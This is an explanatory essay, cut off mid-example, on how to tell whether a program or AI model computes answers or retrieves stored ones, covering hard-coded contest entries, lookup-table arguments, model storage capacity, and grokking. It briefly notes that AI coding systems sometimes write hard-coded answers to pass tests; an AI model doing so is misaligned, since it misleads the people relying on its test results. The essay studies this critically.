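# Memorisation or Problem-Solving: How to Tell Whether an AI System Computes Its Answers or Retrieves Them

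## How does a program that stores the answers differ from one that solves the problem?

An AI system can answer a question correctly by working out the answer, or by repeating one it has stored or can look up. Both methods produce the same answer, but they differ in how well they handle new questions. A system that multiplied two long numbers can usually multiply another pair, while a system that had only seen that one product cannot. If stored answers explain a high mark in mathematics, the mark is not good evidence that the system can help with unfamiliar mathematics.

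Retrieval means giving an answer that already exists in the system's own store or in a source it can reach. The simplest store is a lookup table, a list that pairs each input with its output, which a program searches instead of computing the output. A programmer hard-codes answers by writing particular ones into a program in place of a method that produces them. All of this is difficult to observe in a modern AI system, but anyone can check a short computer program by reading its code. Programming contests have produced many programs that store their answers, and a long-running dispute about whether they should count.

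### How a contest judge marks a program

In a programming contest, each entrant gets a written problem and submits a program that should solve it. Another program, the judge, marks the submissions. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (2017) covers the use of such judges in teaching and recruitment as well as in contests.

Forišek (2006), in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, describes the marking scheme at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. The task setter prepares a solution, a set of test inputs and a way of checking outputs. After the contest, the judge compiles each entrant's program and runs it on every test input. Each task is worth 100 points, and a program earns the points attached to an input if its output is right and it keeps within limits on resources such as time. This is usually called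 black-box testing, because the mark depends only on the program's input and output. The organisers of a school competition at the University of New Brunswick tell entrants in UNB's *Contest rules* that nobody reads their code.

Eolymp, which runs an online judge, explains that the system uses a "checker" to compare the program's output with a file containing the correct answer. For many problems, the two files must match byte for byte; for others, the checker compares numbers to a set precision.

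According to USACO Guide, an independent study site for the USA Computing Olympiad, each problem in the contest typically has only 10 to 30 tests, and contestants can see only a sample of them during the contest. The site also warns that a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

Forišek went through the Olympiad's tasks from 2003 to 2005, looking for incorrect methods that were easy to write and scored far more than they deserved. On a 2004 task called *farmer*, a greedy program, which takes the best-looking option at each step and never goes back, earned at least 90 of the 100 points. He also describes a task for which no choice of tests would help much. The program must find the fewest colours that will colour a planar graph (roughly, a map) so that neighbours differ. Four colours always suffice, and the cases that need only one or two are easy to recognise. A program can deal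 with those and toss a coin between three and four for the rest, and it should get at least half of any test set right. These programs store no answers, but they guess or use a rule that happens to work on most of the tests. Ruling out stored answers therefore does not by itself establish that a program has a correct method.

### Six Roman numerals

Cody is a site of small exercises in MATLAB, the programming language that MathWorks sells. MathWorks' *Problem 63. Encode Roman Numerals* requires a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 3999 and returns it as a Roman numeral. The problem statement more or less describes the method, which is to write each digit separately, starting from the left, and skip the zeros. For 1990, that means M for 1000, CM for 900 and XC for 90.

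In November 2020, in a forum thread called *Cody challenge hard coded answers*, a programming teacher posted an entry that Cody had marked correct even though it does none of this. The entry consists of two lists and a line that matches them up. The first list holds the judge's test inputs, which are 1990, 2008, 1666, 49, 45 and 0. The second holds their numerals, with an empty string for zero. Given 49, the function finds 49 in the first list and returns the item at the same position in the second. Given 50, it finds no match and has no numeral to return. It is right on 6 of the 4,000 legal inputs.

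A program that computes its answers for the same task can also contain a table. With 30 stored fragments (nine each for the units, tens and hundreds, and three for the thousands) and a rule for joining them, it can handle every number from 1 to 3999. It differs from a program that stores the answers because the joining rule produces Roman numerals that nobody wrote into the program.

The teacher found the hard-coded entries by chance. Cody lets people who have solved a problem compare the sizes of accepted entries, and the teacher looked at some because they were so much shorter than the teacher's own. John D'Errico, another user, replied that a good problem should include at least one random test input. One would nearly always be enough to catch this entry, since it fails 3,994 times out of 4,000 on numbers drawn uniformly at random from the legal range.

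MathWorks had already given similar advice to teachers who used Cody for coursework. Students could see the tests because they needed to run them on their own computers, and MathWorks' *How do I write an effective Test Suite in Cody Coursework?* (2014) concedes that a student could therefore pass by writing one "if" statement per test. It recommends generating fresh random data ten times and comparing the student's output with that of the teacher's solution. A user called Jan, replying to bym (2012) in *What do you think of Cody, new service for MATLAB Central*, had preferred to keep the tests visible because some problem descriptions were too vague to solve without them. Jan suggested that an editor could delete the lookup-table entries, or that Cody could add tests later and mark every entry again. Qualified's *Random Tests*, a guide for people who set coding tests for candidates, says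 the main reason to use random tests is to prevent hard-coding, but warns against relying on them to cover special cases such as an empty input.

### Ninety-one hands of cards

All of those remedies assume that the stored list is much shorter than the list of things the judge could ask. Sometimes it isn't.

The 24 Game is a problem on LeetCode, a site for programming practice and contests. The program receives four cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and must return true if all four numbers can make 24 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. For example, it should return true for 4, 1, 8 and 7, because (8 − 4) × (7 − 1) = 24, and false for 1, 2, 1 and 2.

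A blog post, *A "hard" Leetcode problem with a stupidly efficient solution*, avoids the arithmetic. Four cards with nine possible values give 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 hands. The order of the cards doesn't affect the answer, so sorting them leaves 495 hands. Only 91 of these cannot make 24, and the program needs to store only those. It sorts the cards, turns them into a four-digit number (7, 1, 6 and 1 become 1167), and returns false if that number is on the list and true otherwise.

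The list is correct. In *24 game*, another blogger searched all 495 hands and found that 404 can make 24, which leaves the same 91. Nothing in the table program tries to reach 24, and the number appears in the code only in the function's name. Yet the program gives the right answer on every legal input, so it will pass any test that uses only legal inputs, whether or not they are chosen at random.

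The program that stores the answers fails when the target changes. If the target becomes 25, it still returns false for the cards 1, 8, 9 and 9 because they are on its list of impossible hands, although 9 + 9 + 8 − 1 = 25. It also wrongly returns true for 1, 1, 1 and 8, which can make 24 as (1 + 1 + 1) × 8 but nothing higher. Each target needs its own list, and the lists differ greatly. For a target of 2, *24 game* found only three impossible hands.

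A fifth card makes the program fail in a different way, because it still reads only the four lowest cards. From 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8 it takes the four ones, finds 1111 on the list and returns false, though (1 + 1 + 1) × 8 × 1 = 24. Higher cards can also produce wrong answers. With values up to 13, as in an ordinary pack, there are 1,820 hands, of which 4nums, a site devoted to the game, counts 1,362 as solvable. For 1, 1, 1 and 13, the table program's place-value sum is 1123, which is also the code for the hand 1, 1, 2, 3. That code is on the list, so the program returns false, though (13 − 1) × (1 + 1) = 24.

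The search in *24 game* still works after all of these changes. It picks two of the numbers, combines them with one operation and replaces the pair with the result, which leaves one number fewer. It tries every pair and every operation in this way until one number is left. On 4, 1, 8 and 7, one branch replaces 8 and 4 with their difference, 4, then replaces 7 and 1 with 6, then multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24. Two numbers can be combined in six ways, because subtraction and division can each be done in either order, so four cards allow 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of steps. A fifth card raises the number of sequences to 233,280 but doesn't change the method. The target is also an input, so it can be changed too. When the blogger asked for −0.475 from 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the program found (3 ÷ (5 × 6) − 2) ÷ 4.

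A search can also fail because of rounding. The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A computer that rounds 8 ÷ 3 gets a result slightly below 24, so a carelessly written search that tests for exact equality will return false. On legal inputs, the table is, if anything, more reliable.

| Program | What it stores | Legal inputs it gets right | After a change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
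| Roman-numeral entry | 6 numbers and their numerals | 6 of 4,000 | No answer for any new number |
| 24 Game table | 91 impossible hands | 6,561 of 6,561 | Wrong on some hands with target 25, a fifth card or higher cards |
| Search over expressions | Rules for combining two numbers | 6,561 of 6,561, if it handles rounding | Still works |

The Roman-numeral entry stores a table of answers to the judge's tests, while the 24 Game program stores a table of answers to every input the rules allow. The two need different checks, although people tend to call both cheating. Hidden or random tests expose the first kind of table almost at once. They can't expose the second kind, so an examiner who wants to tell it from a search has to read the code or ask something outside the original rules. A complete table is practical only when the number of possible inputs is small, as it is with four cards.

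### Whether a table counts as a solution

Contestants disagree on this. The blogger with the 91 hands partly accepts the accusation of cheating, because LeetCode set the problem to test whether people can write the search.

Users of the contest site CodeChef argued about this in April 2014, in a thread called *Is answering like this allowed?*. A newcomer had worked hard on a program for a problem with 2,500 possible answers, and it ran in just over a second. Other people's programs ran in no measurable time because they stored all 2,500 answers in an array. The newcomer asked what the time limit was for if anyone could run a bad program at home for an hour and paste in the results. The person who had set the problem admitted to being upset but ruled the entries legal as long as the source file stayed within the size limit. Another user put that limit at 50,000 bytes, enough for perhaps 5,000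 to 10,000 values. One contestant, whose program took an hour, decided that submitting its output was "probably cheating" and made the program faster instead. In another CodeChef thread, *Hard coding solutions*, a user calls the practice completely valid when the range of inputs is small, and in a third, *PRECOMPUTING VALUES*, a user recommends stored tables for some problems about prime numbers.

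LeetCode's *New Contest Rule (Updated in Sep 2024)* (2020) lets an accepted program stand even if its author hard-coded some of the tests or precomputed the results, though it recommends that contestants who precompute include the code they used. LeetCode relies on its tests rather than a ban. It hides some of them, and if they prove too weak, it adds more and judges the accepted programs again.

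The unofficial forum for the USA Computing Olympiad is stricter. In *Regarding Sample Input*, a contestant asked whether a program may simply print the answer to the sample test. The contestant was told that it may, but that beyond the sample, contestants should not write out a table of answers by hand. A program may use a table as long as it contains an algorithm that fills the table, and the algorithm may be slow or only partly correct. Another user then tested the rule with a solution to a problem called MooBuzz, which amounts to finding the Nth whole number that is divisible by neither 3 nor 5. The pattern repeats every 15 numbers, with eight such numbers in each stretch, so the solution stores eight small numbers and adds 15 for every full stretch. For N = 10, it adds 15 to the stored 2 and gets 17. The user was told that this is not a lookup table, because the program still computes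 something.

By that standard, the CodeChef arrays fail and a program that fills the same array at startup passes, although the numbers are identical. Modern compilers make the distinction even harder to draw. Algorithmica's *Precomputation*, a guide to writing fast programs, shows how to have a C++ compiler run the code that fills the table, so the source contains the algorithm but the finished program starts with its table complete.

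Whether a table of answers reflects problem-solving depends on where the table came from, which the table itself may not show. The contestant with the hour-long program had clearly solved the problem, though slowly. Someone who copied that contestant's 2,500 numbers could have submitted the same file without solving anything. The newcomer on CodeChef suspected copying because several of the arrays were identical, but another user pointed out that copying would be hard to prove, since anybody could claim to have precomputed the values.

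### From contest entries to AI models

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models ("models" for short), which are neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers little by little until the formula is good at predicting a set of examples, called the training data. For a language model, these include a great deal of text from the internet. A model's training cut-off is the date after which nothing more was added to its training data.

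The part of the contest judge falls to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Like the judge, a benchmark usually scores only the output. Many benchmarks are public, as Cody's tests were, and their questions and answers can find their way into training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It needs no cheat. The author of the Roman-numeral entry chose to copy out six answers, whereas a developer who gathers text in bulk may take in a benchmark without noticing. (AI coding systems do sometimes write entries like the Roman-numeral one, which fits the definition of cheating on an evaluation that NIST, the US standards institute, uses.)

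Memorisation is the storing of particular training examples, so that the model can reproduce them or use them to answer the same question again. Generalisation is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Researchers measure it with a held-out test, whose questions they have kept out of the training data. A random Roman numeral serves as a held-out question for a contest program. Researchers can also use an altered question, which is a known question that they have reworded or given new names or numbers, so that the stored text or answer no longer fits. Changing the target from 24 to 25 is an example. The exposure effect is the difference in score that comes from having trained on the test material, and it accounts for the Roman-numeral entry's whole score.

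Even a good score on a held-out test has to be compared with the score that guessing would achieve. In the 24 Game, a one-line program that always returns true is right on 404 of the 495 hands, or about 82 per cent, so a model that scored 82 per cent on hands that were not in its training data would have given no evidence that it does arithmetic.

Stored answers are harder to find in a language model than in a contest program. Anyone who opens the Roman-numeral entry can see its six stored answers. A language model contains only the adjusted numbers, and a fact or a method may be spread across a great many of them. Researchers therefore have to study the model's behaviour, or laboriously examine the network's insides, to infer whether it stores an answer or computes it.

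Retrieval is a matter of degree, so there may be no clean verdict on whether a system retrieves or computes its answers. The MooBuzz solution looks up one number and calculates the rest. People doing long multiplication recall the products of single digits and work out everything else. A system asked which of two capitals lies further north has to recall both latitudes and compare them. For some questions, retrieval is the right method. Nobody can calculate from the word "Australia" that the capital is Canberra, and a system that tried to infer it from the size of the cities would probably answer Sydney.

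## Can testing rule out a table of stored answers?

A test that keeps to the rules cannot expose a complete table, such as the one for the 24 Game. Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a far larger table would think if it held a reply to anything a person might say in an hour of conversation. Some of their arguments also compare the number of possible questions with the space a system has to store answers, and this calculation applies to any test.

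### Aunt Bertha

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and with a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that passing is not enough for intelligence, by which he meant "something like the possession of thought or reason".

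Block first strengthened the definition of intelligence he planned to argue against. A machine might pass a conversation test by luck, or because the judge was gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist was about 200 lines of code that mostly reacted to key words, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and considered a definition in which intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make.

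1. In one hour a typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. They too are finite in number, so a big enough team with enough time could list them all. The team might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A very simple machine can converse from the list. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
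4. The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so it meets the definition.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers did all the thinking.
6. The ability to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, traces the idea of a table of stored answers to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. They pointed out that a machine with a complete dictionary of arbitrarily chosen responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit anyone's ordinary idea of it.

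Most of the dispute is about step 5. Block rejects the objection that programmers supply the intelligence of every machine. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, much as children do although their parents produced them. But if the table machine makes a pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. Block also denies that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent". He gives the example of Jones, a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until we learn his method, and then we withdraw the credit, so the ordinary idea of intelligence already takes account of how someone gets a result. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees with Block and argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its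 inner workings.

A machine that looks up its answers in a stored table plainly retrieves them. But if the table is complete, the answers themselves don't show whether they were retrieved or computed, so testing them can't rule out such a table.

### A program turned into a table

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, complains that people accept the argument without picturing the table. He limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and estimates that 3.3 × 10^367 different messages are possible. For an hour-long conversation with about 50 exchanges, he estimates that the table would need about 10^17,500 entries. (Fifty factors of 10^367 make 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) For comparison, he gives the volume of the observable universe as about 2 ×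 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit so small that physicists doubt anything smaller could hold information.

He then lays down three ground rules for anyone who argues from the table:

- **The table must be exhaustive.** Suppose the judge gives the name Pradeep and later asks for it back. The table needs one branch for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for every other name. A program that puts the name in a memory slot needs only one branch, but then it is no longer just a table.
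- **Nobody may have filled the table by acting out the conversations.** If an actor answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, the judge is talking to a person. Now let a vast crowd of actors record replies to every possible next message just before it arrives, then work two messages ahead, then three. McDermott sees no point at which this stops being a conversation with actors, even when they record the whole hour in advance.
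- **It must remain possible that a computer program could model a human mind**, conscious experience perhaps excepted. Someone who rejects this has already decided that no program could pass by honest means, and has no use for the table.

McDermott suggests that the table could be made by a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into a finished program. He starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha. It reads a message, works out a reply from its stored beliefs, updates the beliefs and waits for the next message. Compilers sometimes speed up a loop like this by writing out several rounds in full, but McDermott writes out every round. He replaces the first round with a separate branch for each possible message and works out the reply in each branch beforehand. He then does the same for the second round inside every branch, and continues until the branches cover the full hour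 of conversation. Every reply has now been worked out in advance, so the program can discard the beliefs. The result is equivalent to Block's table.

These steps left every reply unchanged. McDermott asks which step would have made an intelligent program stop being intelligent, finds no plausible candidate, and concludes that nobody can simply assume the table is unintelligent.

I am not sure how much the lack of a clear line proves, since nobody can say which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap either. In any case, the argument doesn't show that the table solves problems during the test. The table's compiler worked out the answers beforehand, and the table only stores them, like the precomputed arrays on CodeChef.

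### From possibility to size

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the same table to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who had argued that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. Aaronson assumes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits, a generous limit, before one of them decides that the other is conscious. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice.) A table of every conversation up to that length, with the next reply beside each, would be enormous but finite, and a computer can in principle reproduce any finite table. So a program could in principle pass the test. A sceptic can still say that passing isn't enough, or that any program that passed would need an astronomical amount of time or memory, but Aaronson sees little prospect of anyone proving the second claim.

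A table of stored answers may be possible in principle but too large for a system to hold. Each extra bit that the judge may type doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, while a program that works out its replies may not need to grow at all. Aaronson compares the gap to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He also reports that, according to other writers, explaining how a compact program could pass the test would require us to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and some capacity to reason. He finds this view extremely interesting but is reluctant to say that compactness would make a program conscious. We don't need to settle that question to rule out retrieval from the table, because a system that is too small to hold the table isn't using it.

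### Why a minute of conversation is enough

Shieber grants that a table of stored answers is logically possible, but argues that a judge can still rule it out by testing, with near certainty, given a very weak assumption about physics. He has to reason from a few good answers to a general ability, and then from that ability to a limit on storage.

For the general ability he imagines a black dartboard with one red region. If you throw 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the region is very unlikely to cover less than half the board. Now let a judge draw k questions at random from all the possible ones, and take a system that can answer fewer than half of those. Its chance of getting more than 75 per cent of the sample right is below

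e^(−k/16), where e is about 2.718.

The 16 comes from the Chernoff bound, a standard result about how far a random sample strays from the whole. A system that fails on half of all questions is expected to get k/2 of the sample wrong, so to score 75 per cent it must make only half the expected number of errors. The bound multiplies the expected number, k/2, by the square of the shortfall, (1/2)², and divides by 2, which gives k/16.

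With 100 questions the chance is about 1 in 500. With 300 the formula gives about 1 in 10^8, although the paper prints 1 in 10^10 and adds that a trial of the whole human population should produce no false pass. The slip is harmless because the bound is loose. By an exact calculation, a system that is right on half of all questions has about 1 chance in 11 million of getting more than 75 out of 100, and with 300 questions the chance is below 1 in 10^17. (These are the odds that a weak system passes. The odds that a system which has passed is weak depend also on how common weak systems are.)

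Stricter standards require more questions. If the judge wants to show that a system can handle 80 per cent of all questions, and sets the pass mark at 82.5 per cent, Shieber's general formula gives e^(−k/640) for k questions, so the judge needs about 4,000 questions to get back to 1 in 500.

Sampling alone cannot expose a complete table, so Shieber next counts the entries such a table would need. If the judge's remarks carry n bits of information, there are 2^n possible series of remarks, and a table that covers half of them still needs 2^(n−1) entries. That number doubles with each additional bit, so a table of any fixed size soon becomes too small as n grows.

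He considers the largest table he can think of, one that fills the universe. He allows one bit for every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, or 10^105 bits per cubic metre, and puts the volume of the universe below 10^79 cubic metres. That gives 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. Text carrying n bits of information has about 2^n possible versions, and 2^n reaches 10^200 when n is about 670. English carries roughly one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the table runs out of room at about 670 characters. That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

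The length of conversation needed to rule out a table depends little on the physics. According to current theory, a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, which cuts the total storage to about 10^120 bits and the conversation to some 400 characters. If Shieber's first figure were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the judge would need around 4,000 characters, still less than five minutes' talk. Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might hold a table of any size, but Shieber replies that the surface limit holds however finely matter divides. He claims only that the table is no longer a reason to doubt the intelligence of whatever passes the test, not that passing proves intelligence.

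### Counting the entries

Anyone who has an actual program can measure its length, so the argument need not refer to the universe. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong written during a fellowship run by Alex Altair, calculates how many right answers a table of a given length can hold. It counts a program as a lookup table if the program stores some representation, however compressed, of every input and every output and searches through them.

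Suppose a tester has seen N right answers, and all the questions and answers are different from one another. The table then has 2N entries, each of which the program stores as a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s. The program has to see where one codeword stops and the next begins. That is possible only if the codewords obey a rule called the Kraft–McMillan inequality: add up 2^(−length) for all of them, and the total may not exceed 1. A codeword of 3 bits uses up an eighth of the allowance, so there can be at most eight of that length. When every entry occurs once, the most economical code shares the allowance equally. Each codeword gets 1/(2N) of it and has a length of log2(2N), the power to which 2 must be raised to make 2N. With 2N codewords of that length,

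smallest possible table = 2N × log2(2N) bits.

A table of four questions and their answers has eight entries of 3 bits each, or 24 bits in total. If some entries recur, giving them shorter codewords shrinks the table.

If a program is one million bits long, setting the formula equal to a million gives an N of about 31,400 (the post rounds to 31,500). A program of that length that correctly answers more than N questions, all with different answers, cannot be a pure table, because a table holding that many answers would be longer than a million bits.

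The limit is safe, but it is far below the storage a table would need in practice. In one of the post's examples, a tester tries 100 inputs of a billion bits each. Written out in full, the inputs and outputs take 200 billion bits. For these 200 entries, the formula gives only about 1,530 bits, because it leaves out the software needed to turn each 8-bit codeword back into a particular billion-bit string.

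*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses the formula to advise testers to choose questions with many possible answers, since a table of yes-or-no answers takes little storage. If there are few possible inputs and the method is complicated, a table may be the shorter program, and then counting cannot exclude it. Excluding a table also doesn't prove that the program computes the right function, because it may compute another function that agrees with the right one on everything the tester tried.

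### Programs that are partly tables

Readers of the post soon found programs that fit neither description. One asked about a program that reduces its input to a remainder and then looks that up. With only ten stored entries, such a program can correctly square the last digit of any whole number. The author replied that this is not a table in the post's sense, because each row applies to more than one input. Taking the remainder is real computation, and it captures something true about the problem.

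Hashing poses a harder problem. A hash function turns any input into a number within a fixed range, and a program can use that number as a position in a table. The program then returns something for every input, including inputs that nobody stored, so the table can have fewer entries than there are possible inputs. The reader who raised this problem proposed counting distinct outputs instead of inputs, and the author agreed.

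Another gap is that the inputs in the CodeChef arrays ran in order, so a program could use each input as the position of its output and store only the outputs. That halves the number of entries needed, so a program of a million bits could hold about 62,700 answers rather than 31,400.

Another reader thought the distinction overrated, because nearly all real programs mix stored values with calculation, and it matters more which calculation they use. I think that's largely right, and researchers have found such mixtures inside neural networks. Counting rules out only a program that looks up every answer. Still, if a program correctly answers more questions than it could store answers for, some part of it must be using a regularity that connects the questions with their answers.

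### How much a model can store

Applying the count to a language model requires knowing how much information the model can store. Its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, typically take up 16 or 32 bits each in a computer's memory, but training does not make all of those bits usable for storage. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the usable amount in *How much do language models memorize?*

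Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 tokens (the units of text that a model reads), each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so a string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings had no pattern to learn, so a model could predict one well only if it had stored something about it. A string that a model predicts well can be written in fewer bits, and the researchers counted the bits saved as memorised.

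Models with enough capacity memorised the small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total amount memorised levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 35,700 strings. Across models of different sizes, the average was about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit, so doubling the memory per parameter added very little capacity. Morris and colleagues give a headline figure of 3.6. This is a lower bound, since a better training method might let a model store more.

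Other estimates differ severalfold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The lower figure comes from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got only 0.78 to 0.83 for its own small models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model. It found 2.00 bits per parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be less than the adapter could hold.

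The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from models with at most 20 million parameters. Applying it to a model with a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 50,000, so the result, 3.6 × 10^12 bits, is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

According to the formula for tables, a store of that size has room for about 49 billion questions with different answers, far more than anyone will ask a model. But a hundred randomly sampled questions can show that a system handles most of a space that no table of its size could cover.

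### Two-digit and ten-digit products

Multiplication suits this kind of test because the questions are easy to count and to draw at random. There are 9 billion ten-digit numbers, which makes 8.1 × 10^19 ordered pairs. Order doesn't affect the product, so a table needs entries for only about half of these pairs. Each entry can also hold only the product, if the two numbers determine its position in the table. The figures below assume both reductions in size.

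| Digits in each number | Products to store | Bits needed | Compared with 3.6 × 10^12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,095 | about 57,000 | fits 60 million times over |
| 5 | 4.05 × 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^11 | takes up 4 per cent |
| 6 | 4.05 × 10^11 | 1.6 × 10^13 | 4.5 times too big |
| 10 | 4.05 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 750 million times too big |

A trillion-parameter model could therefore store about one in every 750 million products of two ten-digit numbers. If such a model, without a calculator, got even a handful of randomly drawn products exactly right, it could not be reading them from a table. The uncertainty about capacity doesn't change this conclusion, because even if all 16 bits of every parameter were available for storage, the table would still be about 170 million times too big.

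The training data also limits how many answers a model could have stored. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If every token had contained a complete product of two ten-digit numbers, with no repeats, the data would have covered about one in 2.7 million of these products.

A perfect score on two-digit multiplication doesn't show whether a large model memorised the products or calculates each one, because the model has room to store them all. Together they need about 57,000 bits, which a model with 16,000 parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay, notes that a table for every pair of numbers from 1 to 100 needs only 10,000 entries. A table of five-digit products would still fit in a large model, but a table of six-digit products would not, whether each parameter holds 0.8 bits or 4.

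Even when the numbers have ten digits, counting the possible problems doesn't show how a model answers them. It might mix recall with calculation, as people do in long multiplication, or use a stranger method.

### Questions drawn at random and kept secret

Whether testing can rule out a table of stored answers depends on how the tester picks the questions. Shieber illustrates this with an example from cryptography. A prover claims to know that two large networks of dots and lines have different shapes. The judge secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks, scrambles the labels on its dots and asks the prover which one it is. If the shapes were the same, the prover could only guess, and would answer 20 rounds in a row correctly about once in a million tries. But a prover who has seen the coin flips can answer correctly every time without knowing anything about the networks, and an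 onlooker couldn't tell the difference. Shieber likens this to a "cooked demo", in which a presenter sticks to topics that the program is known to handle.

Public benchmarks usually fail both parts of the condition, because their questions are not secret and their authors choose or write them instead of drawing them at random from everything one could ask. Multiplication problems are easy to draw at random, but nobody knows how to draw at random from all possible questions in biology or law. Even a secret benchmark in those fields therefore supports firm conclusions only about the kind of questions its authors tend to pick.

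Publishing a test's questions weakens the test more, because a model then needs stored answers only for a short list of questions instead of a vast range of possible ones. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text fills about 7 terabytes. If the model stores 3.6 bits per parameter and each character of text takes one bit, it could hold roughly 1/240 of that text, so it cannot simply be a copy of its training data. But a benchmark of a thousand questions with their answers, at 500 characters for each pair, would take up less than 1/50,000 of its capacity.

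## What do neural networks store, and what do they compute?

A network with room to store a table of answers may still calculate them. To find out which it does, researchers usually alter part of the network and see how its output changes. This has given clear results in small networks, but less clear ones in language models.

### Random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels with random ones and trained standard image-recognition networks on the relabelled photographs. A network could get these labels right only by storing them, as with the random strings that Morris and colleagues used to measure capacity.

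One network, with 1.65 million parameters, learned every random label in its training data but scored 9.78 per cent on new pictures, about what guessing would achieve. A larger network fitted 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. When the smaller network was trained on the true labels, it again got every training picture right, but it also scored between 86 and 89 per cent on new ones, depending on the settings. A perfect score on the training data therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorised its answers or learned to compute them.

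Zhang and colleagues got the network to store the random labels without changing the training settings, and training took only a small multiple of the usual time. The 50,000 labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per parameter, which is far below all the estimates of what a network can hold.

The result troubled theorists because it conflicted with the classical account of generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, on this account, a learner does well on new cases because it can represent only fairly simple rules. A network that fits random labels has no such limit, yet it generalises when the labels are real.

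Networks can also store some answers while learning general patterns from other examples. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks stored those and still learned from the rest. Their accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. A network trained on purely random labels still learns something about the pictures. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that such training can speed up or hinder later training on other labels.

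### From storing to calculating

In modular arithmetic, counting returns to zero at a fixed number, called the modulus, as the hours do on a clock. When the modulus is small, there are few enough sums that researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half the table for division modulo 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Within 1,000 training steps the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly. On the other half of the table it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get those questions right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking". A tester who examined the network at step 10,000 would have correctly concluded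 that it had memorised its training data, but that conclusion would no longer have held after enough further training.

The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. For one operation, when the network trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced the same delay with images, language and molecules, and found ways to eliminate it in arithmetic.

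Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network does once it generalises. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on addition modulo 113. After roughly 10,000 passes through a training set containing 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it got nearly all the others right. It had learned to add by turning numbers into rotations, a method nobody had programmed into it.

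### Adding by rotation

The method is easier to follow with seven numbers than with 113. For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 9 − 7 = 2.

1. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly round a circle, a seventh of a turn (51.4 degrees) apart. This puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
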